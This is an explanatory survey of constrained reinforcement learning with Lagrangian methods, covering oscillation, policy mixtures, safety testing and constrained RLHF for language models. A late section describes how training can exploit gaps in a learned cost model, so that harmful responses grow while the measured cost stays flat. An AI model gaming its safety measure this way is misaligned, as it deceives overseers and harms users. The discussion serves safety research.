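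They also ran dual descent on this example for 1,000 rounds of 10 steps each. In the last 20 rounds, the agent's probability of staying in R1 was always 0 or 1, and it jumped to 1 in round 989, when λ₁ passed 1. The optimal policy spends an average of 1/3 of its time in R1. No single round matched that fraction exactly, but the average over all rounds was 1/3.

A primal-dual run of 400,000 rounds produced the same jumps with a delay. The multiplier λ₁ passed 1 at about round 382,000, but the policy switched only at about round 390,000 because the agent had to relearn how to act under the new multiplier. Meanwhile, λ₁ kept rising, and the temporary violations were larger than under dual descent. In general, stopping either method at some round and deploying the current policy does not guarantee a near-optimal policy.

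### What a zero gap leaves unproved

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) develops an agent that can adapt quickly when the costs in its environment change. Its background section states that Lagrangian relaxation is "guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy" given infinite data and cites the zero duality gap as the reason, but the monitoring problem is a counterexample.

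A zero duality gap means that D* equals P*. Proving that the policy converges also requires showing that the updates converge and specifying how to choose among tied maximisers. Apart from some random exploration, the agent of Girstl and colleagues takes the action with the highest value after the penalty. With a fixed multiplier, it therefore follows a deterministic rule, and on the two-route problem it would always or never go fast. Their experiments don't depend on the claim that the policy converges, but a designer who relied on it might deploy the last policy without checking that it meets the constraint.

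Rozada and colleagues are more careful about their own zero-gap theorem for deterministic policies. They warn that recovering an optimal policy can be difficult even when λ* is known, and they design their algorithm to account for this difficulty.

### Drawing from the training policies

The most direct remedy is to save the policies from every training round and deploy them as a mixture. The usual convergence theorems for primal-dual methods apply to this mixture and bound both its reward loss and its excess cost by a small ε.

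Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object to mixtures because of memory and safety. Storing 10,000 policies takes 40 gigabytes if each is a network with a million four-byte parameters. The guarantee also holds only on average over the random draw of a policy, so any one policy in the mixture may violate the constraint badly.

The designer can reduce the memory needed to store the policies. The best mixture for a single budget needs at most two of them, so the designer can measure V_r and V_c for each saved policy, solve a small linear program for the best weights, and delete the policies that receive no weight. With real data, the accuracy of the cost estimates limits the quality of the mixture.

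The safety objection is harder to answer, and it makes the timing of the draw important. If each of a company's 100 robots draws its policy once, at installation, about 20 will go fast on every trip for as long as they are in service. The fleet as a whole stays within budget, but the people near those 20 robots face five times the budgeted cost every day.

Another common practice is to deploy the saved policy with the highest reward among those that meet the budget. After dual descent, this gives the two-route robot a policy that never goes fast and earns 4. After the primal-dual run in the previous section, the designer could pick the policy from round 9, when the robot went fast on 16% of its trips and earned 4.96. But the theory doesn't guarantee that a run passes close to the best policy.

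### Averaging into a single policy

A designer can also merge the mixture into one stationary policy by averaging the training policies' occupancy measures and converting the average into action probabilities, as in the zero-gap proof. The merged policy has the same expected reward and cost as the mixture, but it randomises during the episode, so one unlucky draw no longer fixes all of the agent's behaviour. The designer stores only one table of action probabilities.

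Averaging the action probabilities directly isn't equivalent, as the ward example showed, and it can break the constraint. Suppose training on the monitoring problem settles into a pattern where the agent stays in R1 for 1/6 of the rounds and in R2 for another 1/6. In the other 2/3, it returns to R0 at every opportunity and visits R1 and R2 equally often. Over all rounds, the agent spends 1/3 of its time in each place, as required.

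The policy tells the agent to stay in R1 in only one round out of six, so the averaged probability of staying there is 1/6. An agent that follows the averaged probabilities spends 27% of its time in R1 and 27% in R2, and misses both requirements. Half of all the time in R1 comes from rounds in which the agent stays there, so averaging the occupancy measures gives a merged policy that stays with probability 1/2, which is optimal. The two averages differ because an agent that stays in R1 spends far more time there than one that passes through, and only the occupancy measure accounts for this.

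Calvo-Fullana and colleagues write the average policy as the sum of the policies divided by their number. This recovers an optimal policy if the formula means a mixture of the policies or an average of their occupancy measures, but not if it means an average of their action probabilities.

Averaging the weights of neural networks has even less justification. Take a network with one weight θ that goes fast with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). It almost always goes fast at θ = 5 and almost never at θ = −5. With one fast policy for every four slow ones, the average weight is −3, which gives a fast share of 0.05 instead of 0.2. Changing the fast policy's weight to θ = 25 barely changes its behavior, but it raises the average weight to 1, the fast share to 0.73, and the cost to 7.3.

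For large networks, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it a difficult problem in itself to describe the average policy without storing every set of parameters. One workaround is to run the mixture in a simulator and train a new network to imitate its actions, using the discount factor to give later steps less weight. The designer must then measure the new network's cost separately, because imitation errors can push it over the budget.

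### Carrying the price at run time

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the switching and build it into the deployed agent. They call their method state augmentation, because the price becomes part of the state:

1. Train one network to choose actions for any state and any price λ, with reward r − λc and a range of sampled prices.
2. Deploy it with λ = 0.
3. Follow the network at the current price for T₀ steps.
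4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η × (average cost per step − budget per step)), return to step 3 and continue for as long as the agent operates.

The agent learns nothing new after the first step. The Lagrange multiplier records past overuse of the budget, since it rises after steps that use a lot of the budget and falls after steps that use little. It can't fall below zero, which limits how much unused budget the agent can save up. The agent stores only one network, plus one number for each budget.

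The theorem concerns long-run averages and assumes that some policy's long-run cost is strictly below the budget, that the network finds a policy that exactly maximises the Lagrangian for every multiplier, and that the cost measured over T₀ steps is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run cost. Under these assumptions, the average cost of a single endless run stays within the budget with probability 1, which is stronger than a guarantee about the average over draws. The expected reward per step is within ηB²/2 of the best, where B bounds the difference between the cost of a step and the budget per step.

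For the two-route robot, the budget per trip is 0.2 and B is 0.8. With η = 0.05 and an update after every trip, the theorem bounds the loss at 0.016 per trip, compared with a best reward of 0.52. The robot loses nothing in the long run, because it settles into going fast on every fifth trip.

Before that, however, it goes fast on its first 15 trips while the multiplier rises from 0 to 0.6. This is harmless in an endless run, but not if the designer resets the multiplier at the start of every episode. With episodes that last ten trips on average, most end before the multiplier reaches 0.6, and V_c is 8.4, over four times the budget. The designer can avoid this by carrying the multiplier over from one episode to the next.

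The agent must also measure its cost during deployment, which a mixture doesn't require. If the robot's cost sensor fails and reports zero, the Lagrange multiplier falls, and within a few trips the robot goes fast every time.

In the larger test, an agent moved around a square with four regions and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them, respectively. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met these requirements. The test had no reward to maximise beyond them, so it supports the claim about feasibility but not the one about near-optimal reward.

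### An entropy bonus

The methods so far work around the ties, but a small change to the reward can remove them. Suppose the robot receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of its choice before every trip. If it goes fast with probability x, the entropy is

H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x),

which is zero for a deterministic choice and largest at x = 0.5. At price λ, the robot now maximises

x(1 − λ) + 0.4(1 − x) + τH(x).

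The bonus makes this function strictly concave, so it has a single maximum. Setting its derivative to zero gives

ln(x/(1 − x)) = (0.6 − λ)/τ.

The robot uses its budget exactly when x = 0.2. The left side is then −ln 4, so the right price is

λ = 0.6 + τ ln 4.

The multiplier is 0.739 for τ = 0.1 and 0.614 for τ = 0.01. At either value, the robot's only best policy is the one the designer wants. The table gives the best share of fast trips for several values of the multiplier.

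| Price λ | No bonus | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | above 0.999 |
| 0.6 | any share | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.614 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 0.739 | 0 | 0.20 | below 0.001 |

The designer has to learn the multiplier with the bonus in place. At the old multiplier of 0.6, the robot goes fast half of the time for any τ, and its cost is 5. A small τ also requires a very precise multiplier. If the multiplier is 0.01 too low, the cost rises from 2 to 2.2 with τ = 0.1, but to about 4 with τ = 0.01.

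A large τ can lower the reward. The two-route robot loses nothing, because its best share is 0.2 with or without the bonus. The robot with a medium route does best by always taking that route, which earns 6, but the bonus makes it sometimes take the others. It then earns 5.66 with τ = 0.1 and loses less than 0.001 with τ = 0.01. In general, the best feasible policy with the bonus loses at most τ ln|A|/(1 − γ) in reward, where |A| is the number of actions.

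### Guarantees for the last policy

Lu and colleagues use the bonus to obtain a single policy from dual descent. They discard the policies from earlier rounds and train one policy with the final Lagrange multiplier. They also shrink the multiplier slightly in every round, as Müller and colleagues do, which speeds up convergence. If they solve the Lagrangian problem almost exactly in every round, the number of policy updates grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε bounds both the returned policy's loss of reward and its constraint violation.

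They then show that one policy update per multiplier change is enough, because a small change in the multiplier moves the best policy only slightly. If training starts from an accurate solution for the first multiplier, reaching error ε takes on the order of 1/ε^3.5 updates, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many. With two updates per multiplier change, the exponent falls to 2.75, and with more it approaches 2.

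Most earlier guarantees of this kind for discounted problems required every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state. Lu and colleagues remove this condition, which a robot that always leaves from the same dock would violate. Their proof covers tabular policies and simple policies based on linear features, if those features fit the action values to within an error of order ε⁴, but it doesn't cover general neural networks. In small tabular tests, their method converged faster than five earlier methods and didn't oscillate.

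The regularised method of Ding and colleagues updates the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together, with the same step size. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ iterations, but the guarantee holds for every policy after that point, so the designer can stop at any later round. If training uses a slightly tighter budget, the last policy meets the real budget, not just the average over training.

An entropy bonus does not suit a designer who wants deterministic actions. For continuous actions such as speeds, Rozada and colleagues instead subtract a small multiple of the squared action. They prove that the policy and Lagrange multiplier converge to a solution of this modified problem if the action values satisfy a concavity condition.

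### Optimistic updates

Ding and colleagues also give a method that stops the oscillation without changing the reward. An ordinary update moves the policy or the multiplier in the direction of improvement given by the current gradient gₜ. When neither is at a limit, the optimistic update moves by η(2gₜ − gₜ₋₁), where η is the step size, on the assumption that the gradient will keep changing as it just has. If the multiplier has been rising, the robot cuts back on fast trips as though the multiplier had already risen further.

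For the two-route robot with a step size of 0.1 and simultaneous updates, the swings around the share x = 0.2 and the multiplier λ = 0.6 grow by 2.5% per round with ordinary steps and shrink by 2.7% per round with optimistic steps, as long as neither x nor λ hits its limits.

Under the theorem, the distance to a solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per round if all optimal policies visit any given state equally often and every state can be the starting state. The factor depends on the problem, and Lu and colleagues object that the constants behind it may be unbounded, so training can still be slow despite the theoretical rate. The designer stores only the final policy at run time.

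Ding and colleagues compared four methods with the same step size. The natural policy gradient method from the previous section kept oscillating, and its final policy violated the constraint. The optimistic method hardly oscillated and reached the highest reward. The regularised method swung at first, then settled at a slightly lower reward. The final policies of both the optimistic and regularised methods met the constraint. PID control also avoided oscillation but reached a much lower reward, which may be partly due to its settings.

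### What people in the corridor would see

All of these methods can give the robot an average of two fast trips per episode, but they distribute those trips very differently. For the figures below, we assume that an episode ends with probability 0.1 after each trip and that the robot with a run-time multiplier keeps the multiplier's value between episodes.

| Deployed policy | Episodes with no fast trip | Episodes with 10 or more fast trips |
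|---|---|---|
| Mixture, one draw per episode | 80% | 7.7% |
| Single randomised policy | 29% | 1.3% |
| Run-time price, updated after every trip | 18% | 0.7% |
| Run-time price, updated every 20 trips | 71% | 7.7% |

Averaged occupancy measures, an entropy bonus and optimistic updates all lead to the same share of 0.2, so any of them could produce the single randomised policy. Under that policy, many episodes still include more than two fast trips.

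When the multiplier is updated at run time, the length of the update period strongly affects how violations are spaced. A robot that updates its multiplier after every trip spaces its fast trips evenly. One that updates every 20 trips makes 20 fast trips in a row and then 80 slow ones, which is no better than the mixture for anyone who meets it during the fast stretch. This robot can easily update often because it has only one state. When a policy's constraint cost shows only after many steps, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues need longer periods to measure it accurately, and longer periods bunch the violations together.

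## Testing a trained policy, and what experiments have found

Before deploying a policy, a designer needs to test separately how far its reward falls short of the best feasible reward and whether its expected cost is within the budget.

### How much reward is missing

By weak duality, d(λ) is at least P* at every price. So for any feasible policy π and any λ ≥ 0,

P* − V_r(π) ≤ d(λ) − V_r(π).

The robot that never goes fast earns 4. At λ = 0.5 the dual function is 6, so this robot earns at most 6 − 4 = 2 less than the constrained optimum. The true difference is 5.2 − 4 = 1.2, and the bound equals this at λ = 0.6.

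The bound has two parts:

d(λ) − V_r(π) = [d(λ) − L(π, λ)] + λ(b − V_c(π)).

The bracketed term is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that λ, and the last term is the value of its unused budget. At λ = 0.5, both are 1. At λ = 0.6, the bracketed term is zero, so the whole loss comes from leaving the budget unused.

A large bound doesn't prove that a policy is poor, because even the best feasible policy has a bound of at least the duality gap, D* − P*. For the machine with a limit on its expected peak cost, the best stationary policy earns 25.7, and its bound is at least 39.1 for every multiplier.

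### Why the bound fails with an imperfect solver

Deep reinforcement learning may miss the maximum of the Lagrangian and so underestimate d(λ), which makes the bound too small. If training at λ = 0.5 gets stuck on "never fast" and gives a dual value of 5 instead of 6, the computed bound for that robot is 1, less than its true loss of 1.2.

Taking both numbers from the same training run is especially misleading. If π also supplies the dual value, the bracket is automatically zero and only λ(b − V_c(π)) remains. Any policy that uses the budget exactly then appears optimal, even if it drives the robot through the corridor without its parcel.

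In a small problem, the designer can check the dual value. Let v(s) be the proposed best value from state s when the reward is r − λc. If

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γE[v(s′)]

for every state and action, no policy can do better than v. The average of v over starting states, plus λb, is then a valid upper bound on P*. If the inequality fails by at most δ, adding δ/(1 − γ) to v in every state repairs it.

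For the stuck robot, v = 4. A fast trip followed by v is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1, so δ is 0.1 and the correction is 1. The corrected value is 5, and adding λb = 1 gives the right dual value of 6.

With a neural network and a very large set of states, the designer can measure δ only in a sample of states, but the proof requires the largest error over all states. The dual value is then an estimate and can't certify the policy. Training several times from different starting points helps, because the highest Lagrangian found is the closest to d(λ), but it may still be below d(λ).

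Finding a better feasible policy gives more reliable evidence that the candidate is suboptimal. If another policy meets the budget and earns 0.5 more, the candidate falls at least 0.5 short of the optimal return within that budget, regardless of how either policy was trained.

### Testing the cost limit on fresh episodes

The safety test doesn't involve the multiplier. The designer fixes the policy, runs n new independent episodes and averages their costs. If the cost of an episode always lies between 0 and M, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability at least 1 − α that

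V_c ≤ average observed cost + M√(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

For M = 10 and 95% confidence (α = 0.05), about 600 episodes bring the last term down to 0.5. A robot with a budget of 2 therefore passes if its average observed cost is at most 1.5. The discounted cost of an endless robot episode lies between 0 and 10, and stopping each test episode after 100 trips lowers the measured cost by at most 0.0003.

A robot that uses its whole budget will almost never pass the test, so the designer needs to train it with a smaller budget. With a training budget of 1.2, 600 test episodes are enough, but the best reward falls by 0.48. With a training budget of 1.8, the reward falls by only 0.12, but a test with a margin of 0.1 takes 15,000 episodes.

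An empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance of the costs, which Hoeffding's inequality does not use. With 600 episodes, a standard version of the bound gives a margin of about 0.25 for the robot that tosses a coin before every trip and 0.59 for the robot that draws one policy per episode.

The test episodes must be new because a designer who chooses a policy for its low observed cost is partly selecting for luck. Suppose 20 saved policies are all slightly over budget and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one policy passes. To limit this risk, the designer can choose one policy first and test only that one, or divide α by 20, which raises the number of episodes needed per policy from 600 to about 1,200.

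Costs recorded during training are a poor substitute for testing the trained policy, because the policy changes from one episode to the next and exploration adds actions that the deployed policy might not take.

### Checking the tail and changed conditions

Since a policy with a low mean cost can still have some high-cost episodes, the designer should also count the episodes whose cost exceeds some harmful level. If none of 600 episodes exceeds it, the designer can be 95% confident that the probability of such an episode is below 0.5%.

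*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes adding safety information to the state, shows how much a mean can hide. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, it recorded these costs during training:

| Method | Mean cost | Exceeded in 10% of episodes | Exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Ordinary Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
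| State augmentation | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The PID method had a lower mean cost than the ordinary Lagrangian method, but its top 1% of costs was worse. State augmentation removed nearly all of the cost and earned only slightly less task reward, 2.81 compared with 2.91 for both Lagrangian methods.

The confidence bound also applies only to the conditions tested. If the corridor gets busier and each fast trip costs 1.2 instead of 1, the robot's V_c rises from 2 to 2.4. The designer should repeat the test with other floor surfaces, loads and crowds, and report each result separately, because an average over conditions can hide a failure in one of them.

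A policy that fails under new conditions may need full retraining. Girstl and colleagues try to avoid this by having an agent separately learn which situations its actions lead to and what those situations cost. When an obstacle moves, the agent mainly has to update the costs.

Tests can't cover every condition, so some systems also monitor their own uncertainty. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, train several networks to predict the worst outcomes of a driving decision at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. Disagreement among the networks suggests the situation is unfamiliar, and a separate safety controller then adjusts how strictly it corrects the car's actions.

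### Symptoms of a failed run

If a policy fails a test, the designer can often narrow down the cause by plotting the price and cost over training.

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The price grows without limit | The budget is infeasible or leaves no slack, or training can't reduce the cost | Train to minimise cost alone and compare the result with the budget |
| The price and cost oscillate steadily | The price step is too large, policies tie at the best price, or there is a duality gap | Reduce the price step or add damping, then compare the best mixture of saved policies with the best single one |
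| The policy is safe but earns little and leaves budget unused | The starting price or the price step is too high | Lower them, or train until the price has had time to fall |
| The policy uses its budget but earns little | Training is stuck, or the permitted policies are too limited | Restart from different policies or use a larger network |

The bound on λ* from Slater's condition, which is 3 for the two-route robot, helps diagnose the first symptom. Since the budget is feasible, a multiplier that stays far above 3 means that training isn't adjusting the policy to it properly.

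Practical guides agree that the Lagrange multiplier's initial value and step size matter. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, warns that large values can lower the reward and small ones can lead to constraint violations. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of simulated safety tasks, includes similar advice and a warning that a strong derivative term in a PID update reacts to noise in the measured cost.

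Giving each state its own multiplier can make training less stable. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that oscillating multipliers visibly disturbed the learning curves, especially for a method that used a second network to predict a multiplier for every state.

### Early results in simulated robotics

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced the Safety Gym tasks in 2019 and found that simple Lagrangian methods were competitive with other safe learning algorithms. A year later, Stooke and colleagues used PID updates and reported the best results on these tasks up to then.

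Later comparisons were less clear. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID and ordinary updates, even after considerable tuning, and no Lagrangian method converged in a robot-arm task. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, rated Lagrangian methods the safest overall but found that they struggled to learn the task itself with robot arms.

### How much the multiplier matters

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic recent study, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four in navigation and four in which a robot should run without exceeding a speed limit. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They then compared three ways of setting the multiplier at two cost limits per task: a fixed value chosen from the sweep, the ordinary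 gradient update and a PID update. They trained each setting ten times for 35 million steps, making 2,480 runs in total.

No method was best in every case. The table shows how often each method's mean cost was within the limit, and how often it had the highest return among the methods that met the limit.

| Multiplier | Within the limit, out of 16 | Highest return within the limit |
|---|---|---|
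| Fixed value from the sweep | 9 | 2 |
| Gradient update | 12 | 7 |
| PID update | 9 | 6 |

In the remaining case, all three exceeded the limit. Some violations were tiny, such as a mean cost of 25.35 against a limit of 25, but others were large. In one navigation task with a limit of 10, the PID update had a cost of 27.5 and a return of 22.3, while the gradient update met the limit with a return of only 6.6.

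The comparison by Spoor and colleagues used only one set of PID weights, with no derivative term, and one learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), so it doesn't establish how PID control performs in general. Their first results with another algorithm gave different trade-offs between return and cost.

The mean cost can also be within the limit when some runs exceed it. For the simulated running robot HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier gave a mean cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428 across ten runs. Costs can't be negative, so a spread this large means at least one run exceeded 400. Someone who trains a single policy with this multiplier might get one that exceeds the limit. These figures come from the last 5% of training, so they don't replace a test on fresh episodes.

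Spoor and colleagues also plotted return against cost for the fixed multipliers. In a task where a robot moves in a circle, return rises steeply with cost up to about 20 and then levels off, so tightening the cost limit from 150 to 100 reduces return only a little, while tightening it from 20 to 10 reduces it a lot. They therefore recommend testing every method at several limits.

The curve for a hopping robot is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. If each policy exactly maximised the Lagrangian at its fixed multiplier, the points would lie on a concave curve, which can't become steeper again, even if the set of policies had a duality gap. The shape therefore isn't evidence of a gap. Imperfect training or the smoothing of the curves could explain it.

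The way they scale the multiplier could also explain it. They rescale the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient, by a factor that changes during training. A multiplier of 1 then gives reward and cost equal influence on the policy update, instead of subtracting one unit of reward per unit of cost. This makes multiplier values easier to compare between tasks, but a designer can't interpret them as marginal prices.

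The useful range of multipliers also varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments. For each one, it capped the multiplier at the largest tested value before the mean return fell to 75% or less of the return without a penalty. The cap was 1 in a simple grid world, 10 in two robotics tasks and 30 in two others. When the multiplier could adapt from episode to episode, it peaked on average at a quarter to a half of the cap, then slowly declined.

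### Tests on fresh episodes and tighter limits

In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) tested trained policies on new episodes, which makes their results more relevant to deployment. They trained each method five times on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and ran 100 test episodes for each trained policy. Four of the methods were standard, and each combined ordinary or PID multiplier updates with one of two algorithms that learn from stored experience.

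With a limit of 25, these four methods had a mean cost within the limit in 20 of 32 cases. On the four tasks that Liu and colleagues repeated with tighter limits, performance fell sharply:

| Cost limit | Standard Lagrangian and PID methods within the limit | The two SGPC methods within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 of 16 | 8 of 8 |
| 15 | 7 of 16 | 8 of 8 |
| 5 | 4 of 16 | 8 of 8 |

The worst violation was in the hopping task with a limit of 5, where one ordinary Lagrangian method had a mean cost of 390.

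Some methods met the limit too narrowly to pass a confidence test. In one navigation task, an ordinary Lagrangian method had a mean cost of 24.1 with a standard deviation of 22. If the 500 episodes are independent, a normal approximation puts the 95% upper bound at 25.7, just over the limit. The uncertainty about the method is larger than this, because the episodes come from only five trained policies.

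Hoeffding's inequality would give far too wide a margin for such a task. If an episode has 1,000 steps that cost up to 1 each, M is 1,000 and the margin after 500 episodes is 55. Reducing the margin to 5 would take about 60,000 episodes. A designer can either run that many in a simulator or use a bound that accounts for the variance.

Liu and colleagues add a second penalty to reduce the usual oscillation around the limit. When an action's learned cost estimate exceeds the limit, the algorithm samples small random changes to the action and pulls the policy towards a changed action with a lower predicted cost. Unlike the multiplier, the weight on this penalty doesn't fall when the policy becomes safe, so the penalty returns at full strength if the policy crosses the limit again.

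The SGPC policies often stayed far below the limit and still earned competitive rewards. However, Liu and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and other researchers would need to repeat it to show that the advantage doesn't depend on the original tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports another improvement over PID updates, using a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. This controller too has been tested only in simulation.

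### Constrained training of language models

The same mathematics also applies to language models. The prompt x is the state and the whole response y is a single action, so an episode has only one step. The reward measures how helpful the response is, and the cost measures how harmful it is.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of responses. They collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, used them to train a reward model and a cost model, and adjusted the Lagrange multiplier during training. Human evaluators judged the language model Alpaca-7B to be more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of this training.

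The usual problem is to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ 0,

where π_ref is the model before this training and the KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from it. A larger β keeps the two models closer together.

This is again a limit on an average. Suppose nine responses in ten have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 10. The average is −0.8, so the model meets the constraint. But under the standard statistical model of such judgements, a response with cost c is unsafe with probability 1/(1 + e^(−c)), so the tenth response is almost certainly unsafe. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain that researchers use the average because a limit on every response is hard to enforce with a neural network.

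### What the theory shows about the gap

If the model can produce any distribution over responses, the duality gap is zero under Slater's condition. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this to find the multiplier before training the language model. For a fixed λ, the best policy is

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)·exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β),

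and the dual function has the closed form

d(λ) = β E_x[ ln E_{y∼π_ref} exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) ].

A designer can therefore estimate d(λ) from the original model's responses, find the minimiser λ*, and train only once. Like the robot's entropy bonus, the KL term gives each multiplier a unique best policy, so training at exactly λ* solves the constrained problem.

The estimate can be too low if responses with high r − λc are rare. Suppose β = 0.1 and one response in 10,000 has r − λc = 1, while all others have 0. The true d(λ) is about 0.12, because training makes the rare response about 22,000 times more likely relative to the others. But a sample of 1,000 responses will not include it about 90% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. As with an imperfect solver, the designer would underestimate how much reward is possible.

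A real language model has a fixed set of parameters, so it may not be able to represent π_λ. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that finding the multiplier in one step doesn't give an optimal model within these parameters, and that standard primal-dual methods often fail to converge. The researchers instead alternate between training the model and updating the multiplier, and analyse the gap that the limited parameters create.

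*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the oscillation with optimistic updates of both the policy and the multiplier. It also warns that theories that assume an exact best response at each multiplier don't match how large neural networks are trained.

### What the language model experiments measured

Du and colleagues reduce the memory needed for training by avoiding separate reward and cost models. They start with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without first learning a reward model. The trained model gives an implicit reward for each response, equal to β times the change in the response's log probability, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. A second round of training combines this implicit reward with comparisons of harmfulness.

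In the full algorithm, people label samples of the new model's responses as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm updates the multiplier using the estimated cost. After K rounds, the bounds on lost reward and constraint violation contain a term that shrinks as 1/√K. More rounds do not remove the errors caused by the limited number of safety labels and by responses that the preference data cover poorly. The guarantee applies to a mixture, meaning a model drawn at random from all K rounds.

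The bound is also far too large to use as a numerical safety guarantee. It grows with the square root of the number of possible prompts and responses, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ 100-token responses. The proof doesn't cover policies with limited parameters, a case Du and colleagues leave to future work.

The versions they tested were simpler. One used a fixed multiplier of 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other started from the model trained with a multiplier of 2 and used an existing cost model to adjust the multiplier during less than an hour of extra training. Both were built on a seven-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2.

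On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, both versions balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than every method they were compared with. On test prompts from the Safe RLHF project, the adaptive version clearly outperformed the fixed one but did worse than Beaver-v3, a model trained with Safe RLHF. Beaver-v3 needs much more memory to train because Safe RLHF trains separate reward and cost models.

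*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) limits the probability of harm instead of average harm. Its main method is designed to stay feasible throughout training. On three language tasks, a primal-dual version came within 0.02 of the main method's utility score. The main method caused less harm on two of the tasks and about the same amount on the third. The primal-dual version took less computation because it didn't calculate a separate gradient for the constraint.

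### Where a learned cost model limits the guarantee

All these guarantees depend on how well the measured cost reflects actual harm. If a cost model underestimates the average harm of the final policy's responses by η, the true cost can exceed the limit by η even when the duality gap is zero and training is perfect.

Training can also make this error larger. Suppose 1% of the original model's responses are harmful, but the cost model gives them the same cost as the rest. If their reward is 0.5 higher than the others' and β = 0.1, training multiplies their odds by e⁵, or about 148, and their share rises from 1% to 60%. This shift doesn't change the measured cost, so it doesn't affect the multiplier. A cost model that is accurate on the original model's responses may therefore be badly wrong on the trained model's.

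The theorem by Du and colleagues accounts for this problem with coverage terms, which measure how well the preference data cover the responses of the trained models. Their second algorithm collects new comparisons during training and favours responses that the existing data cover poorly, so its bound does not depend on the original data. They also criticise the guarantee of Huang and colleagues for assuming that the optimal policy is feasible under the learned cost model, an assumption that is hard to verify.

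Evaluation can repeat errors in the cost model used for training. In their main comparison, Du and colleagues scored responses with reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, which also supplied the cost model for their adaptive version. If the cost models miss the same kinds of harmful responses, training can exploit this without affecting the measured score. They also used GPT-4 as a judge, which is a more independent check but can still miss harmful responses.

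A designer can test the final model directly by asking people to label a fresh sample of its responses. By Hoeffding's inequality, 600 labelled responses to independently drawn prompts are enough to bound the share of unsafe responses to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. About 300 are enough to show that the share is below 1% at the same confidence, but only if none of them is unsafe. Either result holds only for prompts like those in the test, and people trying to provoke harmful responses will use different ones.
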